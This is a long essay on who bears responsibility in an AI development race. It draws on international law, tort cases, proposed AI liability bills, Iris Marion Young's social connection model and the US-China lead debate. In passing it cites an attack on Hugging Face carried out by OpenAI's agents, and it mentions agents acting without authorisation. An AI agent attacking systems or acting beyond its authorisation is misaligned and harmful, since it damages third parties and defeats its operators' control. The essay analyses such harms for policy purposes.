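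When several states cause a harm, the usual starting point is Article 47 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may hold each of them responsible. The injured state can't recover more than it lost, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. The Commission warned against reading this as a general rule of joint and several liability. It distinguished a single wrongful act from separate wrongs that cause the same damage, as when several states pollute one river. When the wrongs are separate, each state answers for its own conduct. Two states that separately rush to deploy dangerous AI seem closer to this second case.

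The International Court of Justice applied these ideas to climate change in a non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. It concluded that an injured state may pursue one responsible state without pursuing all the others, and that scientists can work out how much each state has contributed to global emissions. But to get compensation, the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between another state's breach of its obligations and the damage. In the case of an AI race, the injured state would first have to identify a breach, since no treaty forbids states from racing to develop AI.

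### How far these rules fit an AI race

Finding somebody to sue should be easier in an AI race than it was for Sindell. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and investigators can often trace the harm to one of them, as they traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Courts can then apply the ordinary rule instead of dividing the damages by market share. But that rule makes only the company whose model caused the harm liable. Its rivals may have made it hurry by launching early, but competing hard is not in itself a wrong, so they owe nothing, just as Airbus owed nothing for the 737 MAX crashes.

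The judges in *Summers* mentioned an earlier case in which two drivers raced, one of them injured somebody, and a court held both liable. The drivers had chosen to race each other, and racing on a public road is dangerous in itself. A company in a technology race that releases a well-tested product early has not agreed with its rivals to race, and the release is not dangerous in itself. A company would be much closer to the drivers if it privately agreed with its rivals that none of them would run an expensive safety test.

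The rules for several wrongdoers work well when the companies' carelessness combines to cause one harm. In the version of the hospital example where patients die only if at least two systems fail, all three laboratories count as causes under the NESS test. Joint and several liability would let the families recover full damages from any one of them.

If an AI agent did great damage and erased the evidence of which company's model it was, market share would be a poor basis for dividing liability. Every company made DES to the same formula, but AI models differ in their safeguards, so a careful developer with many customers would pay more than a reckless one with few. A 1972 case that the *Sindell* judges discussed at length offers a better approach. Blasting caps that carried no warning had injured thirteen children, whose lawyers could not identify the makers. The six defendants made up almost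 the entire American industry. They had followed a common safety standard and left some of their safety work to a trade association. The trial judge was prepared to make each company prove that the caps were not its own, if the children could first show that one of the six had probably made them.

The *Sindell* judges refused to extend this approach to 200 drug companies, but it might suit five AI developers with a common standard for monitoring. Its drawback is that it treats companies' joint safety work as one reason to hold them jointly liable. If AI developers expected courts to use it, their lawyers might advise them to keep their safety work separate.

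None of these rules can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a laboratory worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the laboratory's own expected loss is only $5 billion, 1 percent of its worth. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $20 billion on precautions that would remove the risk, even though the public would gain five times that much. Making its rivals jointly liable would provide more money for victims, but courts could do this only if the rivals had also done something wrong. Even then the money might not be enough, and in the worst catastrophe nobody would be left to sue.

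A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so ordinary compensation would be small compared with OpenAI's resources. A penalty based on what such agents might have done could be much larger, but a court would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that didn't happen.

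### Proposals for AI developers

In the autumn of 2026 the White House favoured lawsuits over new rules as the way to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' doubts that American law covers agents that act without authorisation. Several members of Congress have tried to settle the question. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December, would make developers liable for their models' unintended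 actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

An earlier bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025, instead offered developers conditional protection from lawsuits in return for disclosing how they train their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025).

The proposals also differ on whether victims must prove fault and who else in the supply chain might have to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has written two model bills for American states. Under its product liability bill, developers, distributors and deployers can be jointly and severally liable, with shares based on their actual contributions to the harm. Its strict liability bill makes only the developer liable for catastrophic harm, exempting deployers and infrastructure providers. A developer that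 releases a model's weights would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions over the next five years. Neither bill would make a rival liable for having pressured the developer to hurry.

The Institute for Law & AI defends strict liability by arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. The usual objection is that it discourages innovation. The California court accepted a similar objection in *Brown*, where it exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for design defects because it feared that companies would otherwise hold back useful medicines. AI can also save lives, so the objection is serious. But a developer that keeps the profits from a risky model while strangers bear its worst losses has too much reason to release it.

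Amodei took a middle position in November 2026. He wants AI companies to be responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and wrote that "responsibility should be apportioned based on fault". He thinks that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued, and that liability should add to regulation rather than replace it. Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage and largely agrees with it, also thinks liability alone is not enough, because it doesn't give companies the right incentives.

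What this would require of a company depends on what counts as reasonable care. Even if a race lowers the industry's usual standard, companies can't rely on that standard in court. In the 1932 American case *The T. J. Hooper*, tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that their boats could have avoided with working radios. Few tugs had them, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, four weeks of testing could be negligent even if every laboratory did the same.

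If courts apportion damages by fault and each company pays only its own share, victims may not be fully compensated when a careless company fails. Suppose a court finds a bankrupt start-up 80 percent at fault for a $1 million loss and a large developer 20 percent at fault. The victim gets only the developer's $200,000. A legislature could keep apportionment by fault and reduce this problem by requiring developers to carry insurance or by making the solvent company cover the rest.

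## The duty to change the conditions that make everyone race

If a court makes all three laboratories in the hospital example pay for the shutdown, the victims get their money. But hospitals still sign long contracts with whoever is first, so a fourth laboratory has the same reason to cut its testing as the first three had. Liability law doesn't settle who must change those conditions. Under Iris Marion Young's social connection model, the duty belongs to everyone who helps keep them in place. Young developed the model in lectures, essays and a book, *Responsibility for Justice*, which she had not finished when she died in 2006.

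### Homeless without being wronged

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, an invented single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys the building where she and her two children live, to turn it into flats for sale. Sandy isn't sorry to leave, because the building is falling apart and her bus commute takes more than three hours a day. But the few flats near the mall cost too much. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, having spent her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as landlords there usually do. She can't pay it, and may soon be homeless.

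Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice, though nobody has treated her unjustly. Her situation results from ordinary decisions by thousands of people. For example, well-paid young professionals want to live in the city centre, so investors pay developers to convert old buildings. Her first landlord didn't have to sell, but neither law nor custom requires landlords to find new homes for their tenants. Sandy isn't at fault, since she has a steady job and follows the rules. Her situation isn't bad luck, like a lightning strike, because anyone who knows the housing market could predict that many people will end up in it. Young would blame a landlord who discriminated or neglected repairs, but she finds nobody to blame for the general shortage.

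She also explains why such conditions last. People act on shared expectations and so help make them come true. Families move to the suburbs because they think life is better there, good schools and shops follow, and the city neighbourhoods they left get worse. Old planning decisions survive as roads and railway lines that later residents must live with. And many people's actions combine into results that nobody intended, which then limit what the next person can choose.

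The same things happen in a technology race. Investors who expect the race to continue put money into whichever company looks likely to win, which gives the others a reason to hurry. A company that built a data centre for a fast race has to earn back the cost, whatever it now thinks about speed. A laboratory that enters the hospital market after the shutdown finds that four weeks of testing is normal, though none of the first three laboratories wanted that.

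### Five differences from the liability model

Under Young's liability model, which covers both blame and compensation, agents are responsible for a harm if their voluntary and informed acts caused it. She thinks every legal system needs this model, but that it isn't enough where injustice is structural. She supplements it with a social connection model, which differs from it in five ways.

Under the liability model we single out culprits, and finding one person guilty usually clears the other suspects. Under Young's own model, one person's guilt doesn't clear anyone else, so clothing brands and their customers remain responsible even after a factory owner is convicted. In the hospital race, a court might find that only the laboratory that first went down to four weeks was negligent. The other two laboratories would still share the duty to change the race. So would the hospitals, because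 their long contracts made being first so valuable, even though they were victims of the shutdown and nobody would think of suing them.

The liability model also treats a harm as a departure from normal conditions and assumes that those conditions are acceptable. Young questions those conditions. An ordinary inquiry into the shutdown would check whether each laboratory had met the industry's four-week standard. Young would ask how four weeks became the standard, and why hospitals don't wait for a better-tested product.

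Young's model is mainly forward-looking, because a structural injustice is still going on. An oil spill is a finished event, but the pressures that produce sweatshops remain after the police close one down. Young still thinks we need to know a structure's history to understand how it works, even if we aren't looking for culprits. In a race, this could mean finding out which contract or product launch first made everyone hurry, so that participants can be ready for the next one.

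Contributors also share the responsibility, in a sense that Young takes from the philosopher Larry May. Each contributor is personally responsible, though nobody can say exactly which part of the outcome is theirs. This differs from the way a company can be responsible as a whole without any particular member being responsible. So when a laboratory says that "the industry" ought to slow down, it is describing a duty that it has itself.

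The last difference is that contributors can carry out this responsibility only by acting together. One shopper who stops buying clothes from sweatshops won't change the factories. Similarly, if laboratory A tests for twelve weeks while its rivals carry on as before, it may be behaving well, but it hasn't yet met its responsibility under Young's model, because the conditions are the same. If it tests for four weeks and spends the year persuading its rivals, the hospitals and the health ministry to agree on twelve, it has done more to meet that responsibility, though we might still blame it for the four weeks. Sometimes A can test properly and change the conditions at the same time, as when its visible testing persuades B that it is safe to test as well.

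Young keeps blame out of her model partly because she thinks people who feel accused look for an excuse or for somebody else to accuse. They easily find both in a structural injustice, because others did contribute and the constraints are real. An AI company accused of racing can always name a rival. Young thinks people will do more if asked to change the rules together. She may be right, but she gives little evidence, and public blame may make some companies join agreements they would otherwise have ignored.

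### Whether the model fits a race

Young's favourite example, the clothing industry, is a kind of race. Factories undercut one another to win orders, and poor countries compete for factories by exempting special export zones from taxes and regulations. A state that enforces minimum standards lets decent employers treat workers properly without losing business to less scrupulous ones. Young accepts that some poor governments can't easily do this, but says American governments have no excuse. Her model therefore already covers people who contribute to a harm because their competitors leave them little choice.

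This duty also covers people who live under different governments. Young argues that obligations of justice come from social connection, so we can owe justice to people outside our own political community, which many philosophers have denied. She cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that we have obligations to everyone whose activities we take for granted when we act. For Young, people can be connected by competition as well as by cooperation. An American laboratory is connected to a Chinese laboratory in this sense if it plans its next release around what the Chinese laboratory is likely to do.

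The harm from an AI race is harder to fit into Young's account, because she defines structural injustice as domination or deprivation for some and advantages for others. Sweatshop workers suffer while the brands profit, but an AI catastrophe might kill the heads of the AI companies along with everyone else.

Schiff, in *Power and Responsibility*, deals with a similar difficulty in applying the model to global warming, which in principle affects everyone. Schiff answers that warming affects people unequally, because rich countries can respond to it more easily than poor ones. This works for many of the harms an AI race might do. If criminals shut down a hospital's systems, patients with another hospital nearby are safer than patients without one. It doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody could buy protection from that.

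For that case we can start from domination instead. *The Benchmark Trap* explains that Young uses the word for political exclusion, which bars people from making the decisions that govern their lives. A few companies and governments are deciding how large a risk billions of people will run, and most of those people have almost no say. This is unjust even if the decision-makers run the same risk, just as a bus driver who speeds is in as much danger as the passengers but chose the speed without them.

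Anyone who finds this argument strained can drop the word "injustice". Browne and McKeown (2024), in *What Is Structural Injustice?*, summarise Jonathan Wolff's distinction between structural harm, which is merely an unfortunate result of structural processes, and structural injustice, which also requires an identifiable reason to call the harm unjust. If an AI catastrophe would be only a structural harm, the duty to prevent it needs another basis. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses one possibility from the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that all human beings, because they can reason with one another, are jointly responsible for identifying the problems their collective actions cause and solving them through discussion. This covers dangers to everyone, but it doesn't explain why a participant in a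 race should do more than a bystander.

Harm is also easier to trace in a race among a few companies than in Young's examples. Jude Browne, in a chapter of the book she edited with McKeown, suggests that untraceability could be a defining feature of structural injustice as Young understands it. Nobody can say which home buyer made Sandy homeless. But when only about five companies build the leading AI systems, investigators can often find out which of them did what, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face. Young's model therefore fits an AI company's customers and small investors better than it fits the company. The company shares the duty to change the race, but it can still be blamed for its own acts.

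### Objections to the model

Young says her model doesn't assign blame. In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who put off a forward-looking duty for too long can become blameworthy. Moellendorf turns this into a dilemma in *Economic contagion and a pro-poor social epidemiology* (2021). If people who neglect the duty are to blame, then so are exploited workers who fail to resist, which means blaming victims. If nobody is to blame for neglecting it, it is hard to see how it was a duty.

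Young's own answer was that we can criticise people for doing too little without blaming them. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, compares this to telling a student to read a certain work and then rewrite part of a paper, which implies that the part is inadequate but doesn't blame the student. But it would be as wrong to criticise enslaved workers for not organising as to blame them. A better reply, which Gunnemyr also considers, is to accept Nussbaum's point. A chief executive who takes over a company in financial trouble isn't to blame for the trouble, but she will be if she ignores it. The same is true of somebody who takes over an AI laboratory in the middle of a race. Young's main claim still holds, because it requires only that the duty doesn't arise from blame. Victims who can't act safely have an excuse, so we needn't blame them.

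Gunnemyr's own objection is that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. To show that it isn't necessary, Gunnemyr imagines a group that could, with little sacrifice, change the conditions that lead parents to sell their daughters to brothels in Thailand. The group surely ought to do so, even if its members have never been involved in the trade. McKeown has replied, in effect, that everyone is connected to such practices through the world economy. Gunnemyr answers with an imaginary community of scientists who have been cut off from that economy for years. If they had an invention that would greatly improve conditions in clothing factories, and could share it with little sacrifice, it seems that they should.

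Participation isn't enough to make someone responsible either, because some participants have no reasonable chance to change anything. Gunnemyr mentions single parents who barely get by on several low-paid jobs, and girls locked up in brothels. Gunnemyr also finds it odd that Young gives so much weight to what people are able to do when she decides what they owe, but none when she decides whether they owe anything.

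The first half of this objection matters a good deal for races. A state with no AI industry might be the only one both the American and Chinese governments trust to run inspections. If only participants have a duty, that state needs no reason to refuse. A laboratory could also escape its duty by closing, and an investor by selling shares, even if they could still influence the remaining companies. Gunnemyr suggests other grounds for the duty, including having caused the injustice, benefiting from it and being able to change it.

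The best reply is to concede that outsiders have a duty too, but maintain that participants have an extra one. In Moellendorf's example, a child is drowning in a pond. Anyone who can rescue her should, but whoever pushed her in has a special duty to. Likewise, outsiders who could slow a dangerous race ought to help, and participants have a further reason to because they helped create the danger.

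It isn't obvious who counts as a participant. Moellendorf tests Young's idea on the financial crisis that began in 2007. Counting only people who follow an institution's rules would leave out the millions who stopped paying their mortgages, though their defaults helped cause the crisis. Counting everyone who responds to the rules would include workers who strike against them. Moellendorf therefore counts everyone who responds to the rules except those trying to change them. Some AI companies both race and campaign for limits on racing, so we should probably apply the exception to particular acts rather than to whole companies. Anthropic's chief executive isn't adding to the race when he calls for pacing, but the company may be when it releases its next model.

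Moellendorf would rather give the special duty to those who benefit, which spares the victims. In the AI race, it would fall on companies such as successful chip makers. But this approach might miss a company that loses money on every model it sells and still pushes its rivals to move faster.

Goodin and Barry (2021), in *Responsibility for structural injustice*, also point out that Young treats responsibility for past structural injustice as individual and responsibility for preventing it in future as collective. These pairings don't always hold in a race. Suppose a company, acting alone, successfully lobbied last year against a rule that would have made every laboratory test for twelve weeks. That company is individually responsible for something it did to the structure itself. Young could reply that she never meant to draw the division so sharply, since she says that both of her models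 look backward and forward and differ in emphasis. Even so, anyone who relies on her division could easily overlook this company, which should both answer for what it did and help to put it right.

A more practical complaint is that people can't work out from the model what to do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler had called for clear principles to guide individuals involved in large social processes. Young doubted that new principles were the main need, and thought people first needed a way to see how their own acts were connected to those processes. She held that people have considerable discretion in how they carry out the responsibility, and admitted that most of us take part in more unjust processes than we could ever work to change. Elsewhere she suggested four considerations, including power, for deciding who should do what. Moellendorf defends duties of this kind because they give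 people a reason to act even when they don't specify exactly how. Erck, in *Taking responsibility responsibly*, asks what the goal of correcting an injustice requires of those who take on the responsibility, since presumably not just any action would fulfill it.

We can be more definite about what has to change in a race, at least roughly, because Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five factors that matter, including trust and the reward for racing alone. A laboratory that opens its test records to a rival increases trust. One that supports fines for badly tested products helps to reduce the reward for racing alone. Signing a statement about the dangers of racing changes none of the five factors unless it alters what rivals expect or what governments do. A laboratory can use this test to rule out some ways of appearing to help, though not to choose which factor to work on.

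### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

McKeown argues that much of the work on structural injustice misunderstands power. She divides structural injustices into three kinds. In a pure case, nobody intended or could have foreseen the injustice, and nobody can remedy it. In an avoidable case, the injustice was foreseeable, and powerful agents could remedy it but don't. In a deliberate case, powerful agents maintain the injustice because they benefit from it.

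By this test, neither of Young's main examples is pure. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that McKeown considers homelessness avoidable, because rich states could end it. She considers sweatshops deliberate, because multinational companies lobby governments to keep wages low and conditions poor, and threaten to leave if either improves. In both kinds of case, she holds the powerful agents morally responsible for changing the structure. This partly solves what Estlund (2020) calls the "culprit problem", the question of how something can be wrong when no one has done wrong. Avoidable and deliberate cases do have culprits, even if they have never met the victims.

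The AI race isn't a pure race. In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described how AI companies might race to the bottom on safety, and by autumn 2026 the heads of the leading American companies were calling for a slower pace.

Whether the race is avoidable depends on what "powerful agents could remedy it" means. If it means that one agent could do so alone, the race may not be avoidable. A company that slows down may simply lose its customers. The American government could require longer tests from American developers but not from Chinese ones, and the Chinese government has the same problem in reverse. If it means that a few agents could change the race together, the race is avoidable, because the leading companies and the two governments know who the others are and are few enough to negotiate.

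It makes more sense to ask what the two governments could do together. Otherwise each could excuse itself forever by saying, truthfully, that it can't end the race without the other. But if one offers to accept inspections and the other refuses, the one that refused is more responsible. Each is also fully responsible for whatever it could change by itself. The United States doesn't need a treaty to make American companies test for longer. It might be worse off if Chinese developers used the time to catch up, and if the harm were great enough, it would have a good reason to wait for a treaty. Even then, it would be choosing to wait when it could act.

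Parts of the race may be deliberate as well, in the sense that somebody keeps the harmful conditions going for gain, even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Bufacchi complains that McKeown doesn't analyse intention closely enough, and the complaint applies here. Suppose a company lobbies against compulsory testing. It is keeping the race going deliberately if it wants to protect its lead, but probably not if it honestly but mistakenly believes that the rule is badly written and would make nobody safer. A chip maker that sells to every laboratory profits from the race, but to keep it going deliberately it would have to do something more, such as opposing speed limits because they would reduce its sales.

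So the AI race as a whole is best described as avoidable. Anyone who claims that somebody is deliberately prolonging it should name the companies or officials and give evidence of their motives.

Mara Marin, another contributor to Browne and McKeown's book, argues that the results of an action are unpredictable because they depend on how different groups interpret it. This makes it harder to judge who has the capacity to change a structure. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus, many white southerners saw only a broken rule. Her refusal succeeded because supporters of civil rights saw it as a demand for equality and rallied around it. This unpredictability is a reason for an employee or a small laboratory to try to change a race even if success looks unlikely. It doesn't excuse governments and large companies from trying, since they have more reliable means.

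### What recent work on AI adds

Drawing on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, Buddeberg applies Young's ideas to the workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label the data that developers use to train AI models. Many have very short contracts, work extremely long hours under surveillance, and earn no more than they need to survive. Buddeberg sees a close resemblance to the sweatshops that Young wrote about, except that far fewer customers know about these workers.

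This is good evidence that AI development involves structural injustice, but it doesn't show that the race causes the injustice. A company with no rivals could still save money by paying these workers badly. To connect their treatment to the race, we would need to know whether it gets worse when competition increases. Buddeberg discusses rivalry only briefly, saying that fear of falling behind China strengthens the AI companies and gives people an argument against European regulation. In a footnote, Buddeberg compares military AI to the Cold War because each side seems forced to develop whatever the other might use.

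Buddeberg also argues that the duty to fight injustice doesn't depend mainly on the chance of success, because collective action can at least help stop an injustice from growing. If this is right, a participant can't drop its duty to change a race merely because an agreement looks unlikely. Buddeberg wants new laws to slow AI development, but doesn't explain how a country could slow its own companies without helping their foreign rivals.

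*The Benchmark Trap* deals more directly with races. Benchmarks are standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models, and whoever gets the best scores wins publicity, citations and trust. Researchers who would prefer to work on something else, such as languages that the main tests ignore, have their work count for less. Nobody designed the contest to have this effect, but the paper classifies the injustice as avoidable because the effects are now well known and the richest laboratories have the most influence over which tests matter. It gives those laboratories a larger share of the responsibility and adds that collective action will be needed to make them act on it.

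The contest over benchmarks is a small technology race, and it shows how a race can be unjust to some people without anyone planning it. It may also speed up the larger race. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models a little by using different models for different tests. A rival that believes an inflated score may think it is further behind than it is and hurry to catch up, as American officials did when they believed the missile forecasts. But the paper doesn't measure whether benchmarks have this effect.

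Its case for calling the injustice avoidable is also incomplete. It says that influential laboratories can change the system, but doesn't examine what would happen to a laboratory that stopped publishing its scores. If customers would leave for rivals that still published theirs, the laboratories could make the change only by acting together. The people it describes as victims are mainly smaller laboratories, badly paid data workers and users whom the tests represent poorly. They fit Young's definition easily, so the paper's argument doesn't depend on whether a danger to everyone can also be a structural injustice.

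## Dividing that duty among leaders, followers, suppliers and governments

If everyone who keeps a race going shares the duty to change it, each participant still needs to know how much to do. An AI company, a chip maker and a government can do very different things about a race, and would give up different amounts by doing them. Young suggested one way to divide the work, and philosophers and diplomats have developed others while arguing about who should pay for climate change.

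### Young's four parameters

Young thought that people could work out what they owe by considering four features of their position, which she called parameters of reasoning.

Power is the influence an agent has, or could have, over the processes that produce the harm. A large clothing brand has more power than a shopper, so it should do more. Privilege is what the agent gains from the way things are. Privileged people can usually change their habits without much hardship, so Young expects more of middle-class shoppers than of poor ones. Interest is what the agent stands to gain from change, and victims usually have the most to gain. Collective ability is access to an existing organisation, such as a union, a church or a shareholders' group.

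In the hospital example, the laboratories have a lot of power because they decide how long to test. The hospitals also have some, because their long contracts make being first so valuable. Patients have the greatest interest in longer testing but hardly any power. If the hospitals belong to an association that buys equipment for all of them, they have the collective ability to refuse any system tested for less than twelve weeks. A single hospital that refused would just get its system later than the others.

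Young noticed that the agents with the most power over a structure often have an interest in keeping it as it is, and she thought the people who want change must put pressure on them. She didn't assign weights to the four parameters, so two people could agree on every fact about a chip maker and still disagree about how much it is obliged to do.

### Contribution, benefit and ability to pay

Philosophers usually discuss three principles for dividing the costs of climate change. Under the contribution principle, agents should pay in proportion to how much they caused the problem. Under the benefit principle, they should pay in proportion to how much they gained from it. Under the ability-to-pay principle, those who can most easily afford the costs should pay them.

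For climate change, all three principles assign the duty to roughly the same rich countries. In a technology race, they can divide it very differently. Suppose a joint testing centre for hospital systems would cost $100 million. Laboratory A, which cut its testing first, caused 60 percent of the rush, made 20 percent of the profits and now has 10 percent of the participants' spare money, so it owes $60 million, $20 million or $10 million, depending on the principle. A chip maker that sold to all three laboratories might have caused 10 percent of the rush and made 60 percent of the profits.

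Each principle can also seem unfair. An agent may have contributed before anyone knew of the danger, or benefited without choosing to. Ability to pay does not depend on history, so a careful company with money might pay for a reckless one that has spent everything.

Governments combined two of the principles in the 1992 UN climate convention. They accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", meaning that every country had to help but developed countries should take the lead. In the Rio Declaration of the same year, they asked more of developed countries because of the pressure those countries put on the environment and the money and technology they have.

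The formula doesn't specify which countries count as developed, or for how long. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for industrialised countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement unless developing countries also took on commitments, and the United States never ratified it. By about 2006 China, which had no target, was emitting more each year than the United States. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target.

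The order of an AI race can change within months, so a treaty that named the leaders and followers might be out of date before it took effect. Attaching the heavier duties to a position, such as having the most capable model, would be safer. Another difference from climate policy is that participants in a race can most usefully give up speed rather than money. Their ability to contribute is mainly their ability to slow down without losing too much, which depends on how far ahead they are.

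### How far a leader can slow down

One reason to expect more of a leader is that a laboratory six months ahead can spend three of those months on testing and still release first. Another is that rivals set their pace by the leader's, so its decisions about speed affect them too.

In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI developers in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, as Bauschard (2026) summarises the argument in *The Race to What?*. If they slow down more, China may pull ahead, which Amodei thinks would gravely endanger the world. He expects Chinese projects to take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he thinks China could use that lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

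Most recent estimates of the American lead over China in AI fall between about three and nine months. In September 2026, Western experts generally put it at around six months (Volz and Metz, 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). A manager at Alibaba's cloud business said China was only "100 days behind" (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lead at up to nine months and attributed it to American chip controls and a crackdown on copying.

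Test scores make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026). But converting that lead into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise. The people making the estimates also often have something to gain. In January, officials at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who suggested that they wanted Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips.

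Even nine months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to use for alignment research. So if his limit is right, their present lead wouldn't give American developers that time. They would need a longer lead or an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. If China still seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

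### Whether the lead sets the limit

Amodei's limit depends on an assumption about how China would respond. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and American developers drop to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead then lasts 12 months, during which the Americans make six months' worth of progress. They gain six extra months, the same as if they had stopped completely until China caught up. But if Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, they will slow down too. If they drop to three-quarters of their former speed, the lead lasts 24 months and the Americans gain a full year.

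Amodei wants stricter limits on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, so he has reason to think that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. The more China relies on distillation, the more American developers can slow down before China overtakes them.

Computing power may also be a better measure of America's advantage than its lead in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has roughly 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore lose its whole lead and still keep up with China using only part of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety and security.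 Slowing down might not lose much time either, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

The figure of 1.9 is a rough estimate, and the argument assumes that export controls hold. Parrack also warns that the lead is nearly illusory as long as other states can steal or distil American models, and recommends using some of the extra time to protect the laboratories from spies. More fundamentally, it is unclear what counts as being ahead. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and trained engineers. A small lead in test scores would not necessarily let either country dominate the other. An overwhelming American lead might also tempt China to act against Taiwan or American AI companies before the lead became permanent.

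The most serious objection to Amodei's limit is that a leader who follows it may never have to stop. A leader that is only slightly ahead can't slow down without risking its lead, and one that is further ahead can slow down only until the follower gets close again. The follower can say that it is behind and has no lead to give up. If China took the lead, its developers could use the same argument.

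Amodei can reply that he doesn't intend the limit to last forever. The final step of his plan is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he wants strict checks so that neither side has to trust the other. That is a fair answer if a leader is working hard for such an agreement, but otherwise the limit is just an excuse. The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and accepts that the United States would give up its lead, arguing that racing to superintelligence is more dangerous.

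A single company has less claim than a country to the argument that slowing down would help China. If Anthropic slowed down while OpenAI and Google carried on, the American lead over China would hardly change. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, put it more bluntly, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous. Anthropic can still say that it would lose customers to its American rivals, but that has nothing to do with China, and the American government could fix it by slowing all of them at once. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies should not make the decision in any case, least of all the one that is winning.

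### What followers owe

Being behind seems to lower a participant's duty, because a follower has less room to slow down and has done less to set the pace. But a follower's pace also determines how much room the leader has. If the Chinese laboratories slowed down by three months, the American ones could slow down by an extra three months without losing their lead.

Followers can keep up the pressure cheaply because distillation lets them skip some of the leader's research. Ng and Chan report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that American companies have accused Chinese developers of illicit distillation, a charge Beijing calls "groundless". Open weights spread the effect to other developers, who can build on a published model that nobody can take back.

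The people who publish these models have reasons that deserve an answer. In a post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, argues that the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives this kind of claim a philosophical basis, arguing that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. But sharing the benefits doesn't require every country to have a leading laboratory. A leader that asked followers to slow down could offer them cheap access to its models in return, though a country that feared losing this access might reasonably want more than a promise.

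Chinese officials and commentators mostly saw the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. In his September essay, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Two days after the essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

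Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the same newspaper that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Amodei and Altman have since said their companies slowed internal development. If that is true, Ma was wrong about the companies, though possibly right about what they want from China.

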